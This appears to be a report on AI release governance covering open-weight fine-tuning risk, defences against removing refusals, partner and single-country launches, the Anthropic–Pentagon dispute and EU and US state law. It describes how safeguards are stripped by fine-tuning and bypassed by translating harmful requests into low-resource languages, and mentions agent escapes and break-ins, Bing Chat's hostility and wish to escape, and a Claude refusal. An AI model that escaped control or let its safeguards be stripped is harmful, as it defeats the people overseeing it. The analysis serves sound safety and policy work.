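All these checks depend on the provider keeping the weights. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, fine-tune it on their own computer and use the result without telling anyone. The developer cannot screen the fine-tuning data, test the new version or recall it, so it has to estimate before release how dangerous the model could become once others fine-tune it.

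OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, two open-weight models from August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to work as a programming agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security contests with hidden targets.

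The tuned model was less capable than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below the High threshold in both fields. It might have added slightly to the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the tuned larger model did not reach High. The findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

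The study is a much better basis for an open release than a test of the original model's refusals would have been. OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the refusals and tested what the model could then do. It also used its own training methods, which few attackers could match.

OpenAI's conclusion is limited by what its researchers could achieve in 2025, while the published weights will stay available as training methods and tools improve. The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a few weeks earlier OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent, which ran on a model from the o3 family, its precautionary High rating in biology. An open model near that level deserves similar caution, because its developer can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

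The comparison with other open models addresses the reasonable question of how much OpenAI's release would change the risk, but it does not establish that the existing risk was acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in frameworks that measure risk against competitors.

The two fields also exclude many harms. If someone removed gpt-oss's refusals, it could write fraudulent messages or encourage self-harm even without any special skill in biology. OpenAI's framework leaves such harms to other policies, which are hard to enforce once the weights are published.

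### Defences and what they cost

Researchers have tested several ways to preserve safeguards during fine-tuning or restore them afterwards. Their results come from different models and tests, so they show the effect of each method but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Defence | Source | Measured benefit | Measured cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data | The 2023 study by Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 19.7%, down from 31.8% | Still well above the original 5.5%; 1,000 examples did no better |
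| Limit changes to the first five tokens | The 2024 study by Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 answered 3.2% of harmful requests after training on summaries, down from 23.4% | Summary score of 50.1, down from 51.7; mathematics accuracy of 37.4%, down from 41.7% |
| Teach the model to recover after a harmful opening | The 2024 study by Qi and colleagues | Harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8% | Win rate in a general quality test fell from 51.8% to 49.5% |
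| Retrain a misaligned model on correct code | Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o's misalignment score fell to 0.1% | Some other bad behaviours did not return fully to normal |
| Steer the model's internal activity towards honesty | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Llama 3.3's misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2% | The original model gave none |

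Limiting changes to the opening tokens looks like the most useful of these for a hosted service, because the provider controls the training software. The method compares the tuned model with the original at every token and multiplies the normal adjustment by 2σ(βΔ). Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, Δ is the token's log probability under the original model minus its log probability under the tuned model, and β sets how strict the limit is.

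At the start the two models are identical, so Δ is zero, the weight is 1, and training proceeds normally. If the tuned model later assigns a token ten times the probability that the original does, the effect depends on β. With β at 2, as it is for the second to fifth tokens, the weight falls to about 0.02, and the model almost stops learning at that position. With β at 0.1, as it is for all later tokens, the weight is about 0.89. The customer's examples can therefore change most of the answer while leaving refusal behavior close to the original model's.

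The method worked even when the training data was openly harmful. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 2 lost about four percentage points on mathematics, but Gemma lost nothing. A customer whose answers need an unusual opening, such as a fixed code at the start of each line, might see a larger drop in performance. None of this protects open-weight models, since anyone who wants to remove the refusals can use ordinary training software.

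Deeper safety training could help with open weights, because the protection would be in the model before anyone downloads it. One method trains a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Llama 2 trained this way lost less of its safety when researchers later fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still remove the protection. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a newer technique whose effect, summed over the whole response, is about three times as large as that of standard safety training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, it was 2.7 times as large. These figures measure the depth of the effect within a response, not its resistance to fine-tuning, so a developer would still need to fine-tune the model and test it before relying on the protection.

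Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data is the simplest defence, and a provider could do this to every customer's data without asking. It worked better against the small harmful dataset, where adding 100 refusals, one for each harmful example, cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%.

Repairing a model damaged by fine-tuning can take very little training. Wang and colleagues needed only 35 training steps on correct code to bring GPT-4o's misalignment score close to zero, and correct health advice worked almost as well. But the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with correct code, which suggests that unrelated good examples suppress general misbehaviour more than they remove the tendency to write insecure code. Because of the length effect that Rao and colleagues found, a provider that repairs a customer's model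 should check that the good and bad examples are similar in length. It should also test the model again after any later training.

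## Launches by partners and in single countries

In a partner deployment, another company or a government offers the model to users, and the developer and the partner can each see and stop only part of what happens. In most of these deployments, the developer still keeps more control than if it had published the model's weights, after which it could no longer monitor or restrict their use.

### How much control the developer keeps

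Suppose a telephone company wants to offer its subscribers an assistant. In the simplest arrangement, its app sends each question to the developer's servers through the API. The developer's filters check every request, and the developer can close the account if it finds abuse. But the developer sees the questions and not the app, so it may not notice that the company is advertising the answers as medical advice.

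The telephone company could instead buy the model from a cloud provider such as Microsoft, whose Azure platform hosts models from several developers. Microsoft has assured Azure customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts. Businesses value that privacy, but it means only Microsoft can spot a pattern of misuse across accounts.

A partner can also build the model into its own product, as Microsoft did with Bing. The partner writes the standing instructions, connects the model to other data and sometimes trains it further. The model's developer may know the model well but never have examined the finished product.

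Some customers want a copy of the weights to run on their own computers. A contract can require them to delete the copy later, but the developer has no practical way to check that they did.

| Arrangement | Who reviews | Who sees misuse | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the developer's servers | The developer reviews the model, the partner its own app | The developer, and the partner for its own users | The developer |
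| Resale through a partner's cloud | The developer, sometimes with tests by the cloud company | Mainly the cloud company | The cloud company, at the developer's request if the contract allows |
| A partner's own product | The developer or a joint board for the model, the partner for the product | The partner | The partner; the developer can withhold new versions |
| Transfer of the weights | The developer before the transfer, the recipient afterwards | The recipient | The recipient, or nobody once the weights are public |

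Real deals mix these arrangements, and a contract can give the developer more rights than the table suggests. But a shutdown takes longer when the developer has to demand it from a partner than when it can carry it out itself, and the developer can demand one only after it hears about the problem.

### Microsoft's tests in India

Microsoft had access to OpenAI's next-generation model from the summer of 2022. That November, Microsoft was publicly testing a Bing chat feature in India, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The feature was code-named Sydney, though some users saw it spelled "Sidney".

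By late November, testers were complaining on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum. One wrote that the chatbot had become rude and, when threatened with a report, had called the threat useless. Futurism's *Beta Busted* notes that these posts appeared more than two months before the Western launch and described problems that Western users later recognised. The posts drew little attention until February 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed them out and Fortune (2023) and others reported on them.

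Microsoft's explanations changed over time. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, and that the lessons had informed the new Bing. It gave Futurism a similar statement, but said only that testing had begun "more than a year ago". Both statements may be true of the project's beginnings, but neither identifies the model people were using in November 2022.

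Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Microsoft's spokesman first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. In June 2024, after the article appeared, Microsoft corrected this, saying that some small tests had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

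Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, gave the same basic account under oath in May 2026. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, Piedmont Exedra reported. But when OpenAI's lawyers pressed her, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, according to TechCrunch. Microsoft's correction is stronger evidence than her testimony, because the company had a reason to stand by its denial.

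Campbell worried more about the precedent than about the model. A good argument for a shorter review or a written exemption is that a small test of a search chatbot takes little effort and teaches the company something, while a full board review of every experiment would discourage companies from testing at all. But that doesn't explain why the board's approval came after the tests.

The order also matters because GPT-4 was still changing. OpenAI spent about six months after the model's initial training improving its behaviour, and released it in March 2023. A version in use in India the previous November would have missed part of that work, so even a favourable review of the finished GPT-4 would have covered a different configuration from the one Indian users used.

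According to Windows Central, Altman attended the board meeting but did not mention the test, and a director learned of it afterward. If so, the directors missed both the approval and the news that users had already reported problems.

### OpenAI's warning before the Bing launch

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down before the launch, fearing inaccurate and unpredictable answers if Microsoft hurried GPT-4 into its search engine.

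Microsoft launched Bing Chat despite OpenAI's warning, and long conversations soon went wrong. The New York Times ran a front-page exchange in which the chatbot told columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the confines of a search engine. Microsoft then limited users to five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*.

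The limits were sensible, but Microsoft introduced them only after the public had exposed the fault. The company had more than two months' warning from the Indian complaints that the chatbot could become hostile to users.

The story of the warning calls for some caution because it came from unnamed sources. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want Microsoft to wait, since it was competing with Bing for some of the same users. But the prediction was specific and came true within days. OpenAI had little power to make Microsoft wait, since Microsoft owned the product and was OpenAI's largest investor.

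### How two reviews can leave a gap

In principle, the Indian users had the protection of two reviews, the joint board's of the model and Microsoft's of the product.

The two reviews cover different things, so a product can need both. For example, Microsoft (2023), in its responsible-AI document for the new Bing, treats an answer as "grounded" if it is supported by sources such as web search results, Bing's store of checked facts and the recent conversation. A reviewer can't measure this on the model alone, because it has no search results. A product team that tests whether Bing cites its sources properly will also learn little about whether the underlying model can help someone build a weapon.

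Microsoft's product reviews follow its Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal rules whose second version dates from June 2022. The standard requires a product team to assess a system's likely effects on people early in development and to update that assessment before each new release stage. Microsoft said the joint review was due before a sufficiently capable model's "first release or downstream deployment".

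These rules can miss a limited test. A manager at OpenAI might reason that Bing is Microsoft's product, that only Microsoft knows who is using it, and that Microsoft will review it before launch. A manager at Microsoft might reason that the model is OpenAI's, that a few thousand users in one country do not amount to a release, and that the full product review comes later. Both would be partly right, but strangers would be using a model that neither company had approved for them. The public record does not establish that anyone reasoned this way in 2022, but the wording of the rules would have made it easy to do so.

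The simplest fix is to count a project as a release, and require the review, whenever anyone outside the two companies can use the model, whether staff call the project a test, a preview or a launch. The partners should also name one person for each launch to confirm that both reviews have taken place, because a second reviewer adds safety only if somebody is responsible for noticing when the first review has not happened.

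### What the contract can add

A developer that cannot monitor a partner's product can still negotiate terms governing it. The most common are usage policies, which prohibit certain uses and can require the partner to impose the same prohibitions on its customers. However, the partner usually holds the records that would reveal a breach.

Audit rights address that weakness. A developer might be entitled to check once a month that the telephone company's filter is still on and that the assistant has no new tools. These checks don't require reading subscribers' conversations, so a partner can agree to them without giving up subscribers' privacy. A right to inspect "on reasonable request" is much weaker, because the developer must first suspect a problem.

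An incident notice clause requires the partner to report problems within a set time. The main difficulty is defining an incident. A clause that covered only injuries and security breaches would have excluded the complaints about a rude chatbot in India, which were the most useful warning either company received. A better clause would also cover repeated behaviour that the partner did not expect, even when nobody has been hurt.

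The threat of suspension gives partners a reason to follow the other terms, but a developer will hesitate to suspend a partner that brings in a large share of its income. It may also be unable to do so. OpenAI can block an API key within minutes, but it can only ask a company that runs its own copy of a model to stop. A contract can help by specifying in advance what triggers a suspension and how quickly the partner must act, so that nobody has to negotiate during an emergency.

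Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that it keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products will launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts this as at least the third revision since the start of 2025. The earlier changes had ended Microsoft's position as exclusive cloud provider but kept a clause on the API.

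The announced terms, which OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* repeats almost word for word, cover hosting, licences and revenue. They do not settle who must review a model before Microsoft builds it into a product, or whether the DSB still has a role in that review, though the full contract may. The question becomes more pressing as more cloud companies host the models, because each has its own filters, logs and staff. An approval that names only the model and "cloud customers" could apply to several quite different products.

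### Anthropic and the US military

A dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War) began in late 2025 and tested how far a supplier can hold a very powerful customer to its contract.

#### A limit that existed only on paper

Much of this account comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work that it obtained through Anthropic's partners. The department and the cloud companies tested each new version before it went into operation, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests.

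Once Claude Gov was in place, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Claude Gov reached the department through partners, but Anthropic's position was much like that of a developer that had handed over the weights.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the usage policy to restrict the department's use. The policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. If the department had ignored those two limits, Anthropic could not have stopped it by technical means or found out directly.

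#### The refusal

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" as a condition of a new deployment. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the people who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

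On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He warned that he would otherwise label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it.

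The department had a serious argument, which Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, put in general terms. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that when a mission depends on a vendor, the vendor creates uncertainty by reserving control over lawful uses. Commanders cannot easily plan operations that depend on a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could phone for an exception in real time. He also cited an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

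The argument supports choosing a different supplier, and nobody disputed the department's right to do that. It gives less support to the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. By August the government had backed away from its suggestion that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models.

#### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the older law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". It also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

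On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not alter the installed copies, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the department would eventually need new versions. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between agreeing and being labelled a threat.

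One piece of the majority's evidence shows how easily people confuse model configurations. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court gave weight to an episode in which Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. According to the California order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and its staff were using the ordinary commercial model, which has different safeguards from Claude Gov. The episode shows that Anthropic's choices can leave a government user without an answer, but it is poor evidence of how the military's version would behave in an operation.

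Anthropic's designation under the 2018 law remains in force, but contractors need to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a contained financial loss to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because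 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for war activities. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his remarks and cites CNBC's report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

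#### What the supplier could and could not do

Anthropic never signed away its limits, and the court record contains no finding that the department violated them. Its real power was to refuse a contract. Refusing was expensive and did not control what the military did next, because OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the split. If only one supplier insists on a limit, the work may simply move to another supplier.

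The case also shows a trade-off for any developer that sells to governments. Anthropic's best defence against the charge of sabotage was that it had no access to Claude Gov, but without access it could not enforce its own policy. Remote monitoring or a shutdown switch would have let it enforce the policy, but would also have made the department's fears much more reasonable. An independent inspector with the right clearance might satisfy both sides, if they could agree on one. The inspector could check how officials used the model without giving the vendor any power over an operation.

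### Trying a product in one country first

A limited launch is one of the better ways to find faults that laboratory tests miss. Suppose a chatbot turns abusive in one out of every 1,000 conversations. A limited launch with 5,000 conversations has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one abusive reply, and it exposes far fewer people to the fault than a worldwide launch would.

A fault can occur during a test without the company noticing it. If only one affected user in 50 complains, the same test has roughly a one in ten chance of producing any complaint. Someone with the power to delay the wider launch also has to read it. Users in India did complain, in a place where Microsoft could easily have seen the complaints. A company that wants to learn from a test needs to sample conversations with users' consent and decide beforehand what result would postpone the next stage.

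People in the test country may reasonably object that they bear the risk while everyone else gets the improved product. Windows Central questioned whether it was ethical to release Bing Chat so early, given the Indian tests and the troubled Western launch. The objection is strongest when users do not know they are testing something, or when a company chooses a country because its press and regulators are less likely to notice a failure. There is no public evidence that Microsoft chose India for that reason, and India is an obvious place to test a product the company hopes to sell there.

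Some users have to try a feature first, so the objection is mostly about how a company picks and treats its testers. A company could answer most of it by recruiting volunteers from several countries, labelling the product clearly and providing a complaint channel that staff read. Volunteers are usually more patient and technically confident than the average user, which makes the results a little too favourable. A company can allow for that by widening the test gradually.

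### Tests in other languages

A country launch often brings in a language that the original review barely covered. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach measured how a change of language affects GPT-4's refusals. They machine-translated 520 harmful English requests and counted how often the model gave a harmful answer.

| Language of the request | Share of harmful requests that GPT-4 answered |
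|---|---|
| English | 1% |
| Hindi | 7% |
| Bengali | 13% |
| Zulu | 53% |

When each request was tried in four rarely supported languages, including Zulu, at least one attempt got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests. An attacker needs only a free translation tool, so weak safety training in Zulu is a problem for English speakers too. GPT-4 is now an old model and later ones probably do better, but differences this large are a good reason not to assume that an English result holds in other languages.

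The protections around a model can have the same weakness. Microsoft's Azure documentation has listed eight languages in which the company specifically trained and tested its content filters, and neither Hindi nor Bengali was among them. The filters work in other languages, but Microsoft warns that their quality may vary. A telephone company in Kolkata could therefore turn on every recommended filter and still have less protection than one in Madrid.

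The number of test prompts matters as much here as it does after fine-tuning. A perfect score on 30 prompts in Bengali rules out only failure rates above about 10%, compared with about 1% for 300 prompts in English. Translated prompts also miss local slang, local laws and the names of local drugs or extremist groups, so some prompts should come from people who live in the country. This makes a country launch slower and more expensive, and a partner with local staff can often do the work more easily than the developer.

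### Features withheld from a region

Developers sometimes launch everywhere except one region and blame that region's law. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would not release its Apple Intelligence features in the European Union that year, arguing that the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, might force it to weaken users' privacy and security. The next month Meta told Axios that it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable.

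Neither decision is evidence that the product was unsafe. A company may hold back a product because it is unsure what a law requires, does not want to pay for compliance, or hopes that disappointed customers will put pressure on regulators. Availability elsewhere does not show that a product is safe, either. It is more useful for release reviewers to ask which requirement the product failed to meet and whether people outside the region would want the same protection.

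At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people in Europe to object to the use of their data for training. The same concerns about children and privacy apply in other countries, so reviewers there had good reason to ask for similar changes.

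How well a regional limit holds also depends on how the developer controls its partners. A developer that runs its own servers can block most users in a country by their network address or billing details, although a determined user can disguise both. Meta published the weights of its multimodal Llama 3.2 models, so it had to rely on the licence. The licence did not grant people and companies based in the EU the right to use those models, but it allowed Europeans to use products that others had built on them.

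## What the law and outside evaluators require of a release

Release review began as a voluntary practice, but the law now requires parts of it. In the European Union and California, developers of very powerful models must document each model's risks by the time it launches. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. None of these laws requires developers to get government permission before a launch.

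### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act places its strictest model rules on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against attackers and report serious incidents.

The Act leaves the details open, so providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a provider must finalise its written safety framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the EU market, and complete a full risk assessment before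 the launch. By launch day it must also give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

In the Model Report, the provider explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. The report includes the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. Officials can use these samples to check whether the provider graded the answers sensibly. The provider also supplies any available reports from independent evaluators, or explains why it used none. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard "goes far beyond current industry practices".

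The AI Office receives the report but does not approve it. If the office believes a provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends its reasons for accepting the risk. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before officials see the test results.

The provider must update the report when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. The code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, a material change in how people use the model or build it into products, and a serious incident or near miss. If the provider is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before it offers the change to customers. The code is clearer about new tools than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, although the provider still judges whether a change is material.

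The EU rules also apply to some partner deployments. A developer may supply a model to a company outside the EU that builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer is still the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded use in the EU, including use inside other companies' products. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models would probably not count as a clear exclusion, because it let Europeans use products built on the models.

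### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing to answer a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office can also appoint experts from an independent scientific panel to evaluate a model, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, so a provider cannot always choose who evaluates its model.

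The European Commission prefers to start with technical talks with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 gave the Commission its first important case. In October the AI Office asked leading developers how they used outside experts and monitored models after launch. On 6 November it followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which ones had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that both companies had been reporting incidents but that the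 Commission lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press.

Companies that sign the code promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. That deadline does little good if a company doesn't know what its agents have done, and Virkkunen said companies sometimes don't.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that have not gone on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A company could reply that a model that escapes has not been sold. The Commission could point to the code, whose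 signatories agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development. But a commitment in a voluntary code may not create a duty under the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information. It does not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model under its new powers.

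### When a customer becomes a provider

An insurer that fine-tunes a model and then offers or uses it is a downstream modifier. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original model.

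Suppose the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, which puts the line at 10^25. Fine-tuning takes about six operations per token of training data for each active parameter, meaning each weight that the model uses to process that token. The insurer's model has 200 billion active parameters, and the insurer trains it on 10 million tokens, or about 20,000 letters of 500 tokens each. The total is:

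6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations

That is roughly 800,000 times less than the threshold, which the insurer would need more than eight trillion tokens to reach. If the insurer could neither find out nor estimate how much computing power the original training took, the guidelines would lower the threshold to a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. The insurer would still be nearly 280,000 times below it.

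This threshold is reasonable for changes that add abilities, since a large gain in ability usually takes a lot of training, but it is a poor measure of lost safeguards. Ten training examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Someone could do the same to a far more dangerous model, with far less than a third of its original training compute, and publish the result.

The guidelines leave some room to act against such a modifier, because the compute threshold is only an indicator, a significant change in systemic risk is enough under the broader test, and the European Commission intends to assess each case individually. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the one-third compute threshold as the condition for becoming a provider, so the modifier would have a good defence.

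Most of the responsibility therefore stays with the original provider. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should account for smaller modifications in its own assessment.

That conclusion is stronger when the fine-tuning runs through a hosted service. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may decide who counts as the modifier, and a host such as OpenAI keeps the weights. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that a model fine-tuned by its original provider always counts as the same model, however much computing power the fine-tuning takes. OpenAI might then have to update its Model Report if fine-tuning materially weakened the safeguards. The insurer could still have separate duties for the finished product, because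 the Act regulates AI systems as well as models.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold. Under the general rules, a company whose modification did meet it would have to document only its own changes. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the modified version would also count as having it, and the company would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks.

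### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. Most of the details on Illinois come from the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* and an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
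|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, defined much as in California | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
| New or substantially modified models | Report at or before launch | Close to California's rule | Report before launch |
| Publication | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Close to California's rule | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
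| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so the insurer's original model, at 3 × 10^25 operations, would fall under the EU's strictest rules but not under SB 53. SB 53 would not cover the insurer either, because the law applies only to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet California's threshold.

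SB 53 does not define a "substantially modified" model, so the developer makes the first judgement. That judgement could be especially difficult for an assistant, because connecting an approved model to users' email creates a very different product but may not change any weights. The developer could argue that it has not modified the model. Under the EU code, however, new tools are an explicit ground for an update.

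The state laws also concentrate on catastrophes. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the Illinois bill published by the Illinois General Assembly, defines catastrophic risk partly by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably not have counted as a catastrophic risk.

A $1 million fine is small for a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, which takes in that much in less than half an hour. The EU could fine the same developer up to $600 million.

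SB 53 may matter more because a large developer that skips a review required by its own framework could be breaking the law. The developer can change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The legal risk could make developers' promises more reliable, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to qualify them with phrases such as "as appropriate".

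The New York legislature first passed a stronger bill, which would have banned a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Illinois goes further than the others by requiring an annual outside audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift from disclosure to independent verification. An annual audit will come months too late to prevent most launches. But the auditor could still find a missing record or a skipped review, and an executive who expects that check has less reason to falsely claim that a release was approved.

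#### Whether the state laws will last

As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules displace some of these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither step is a statute.

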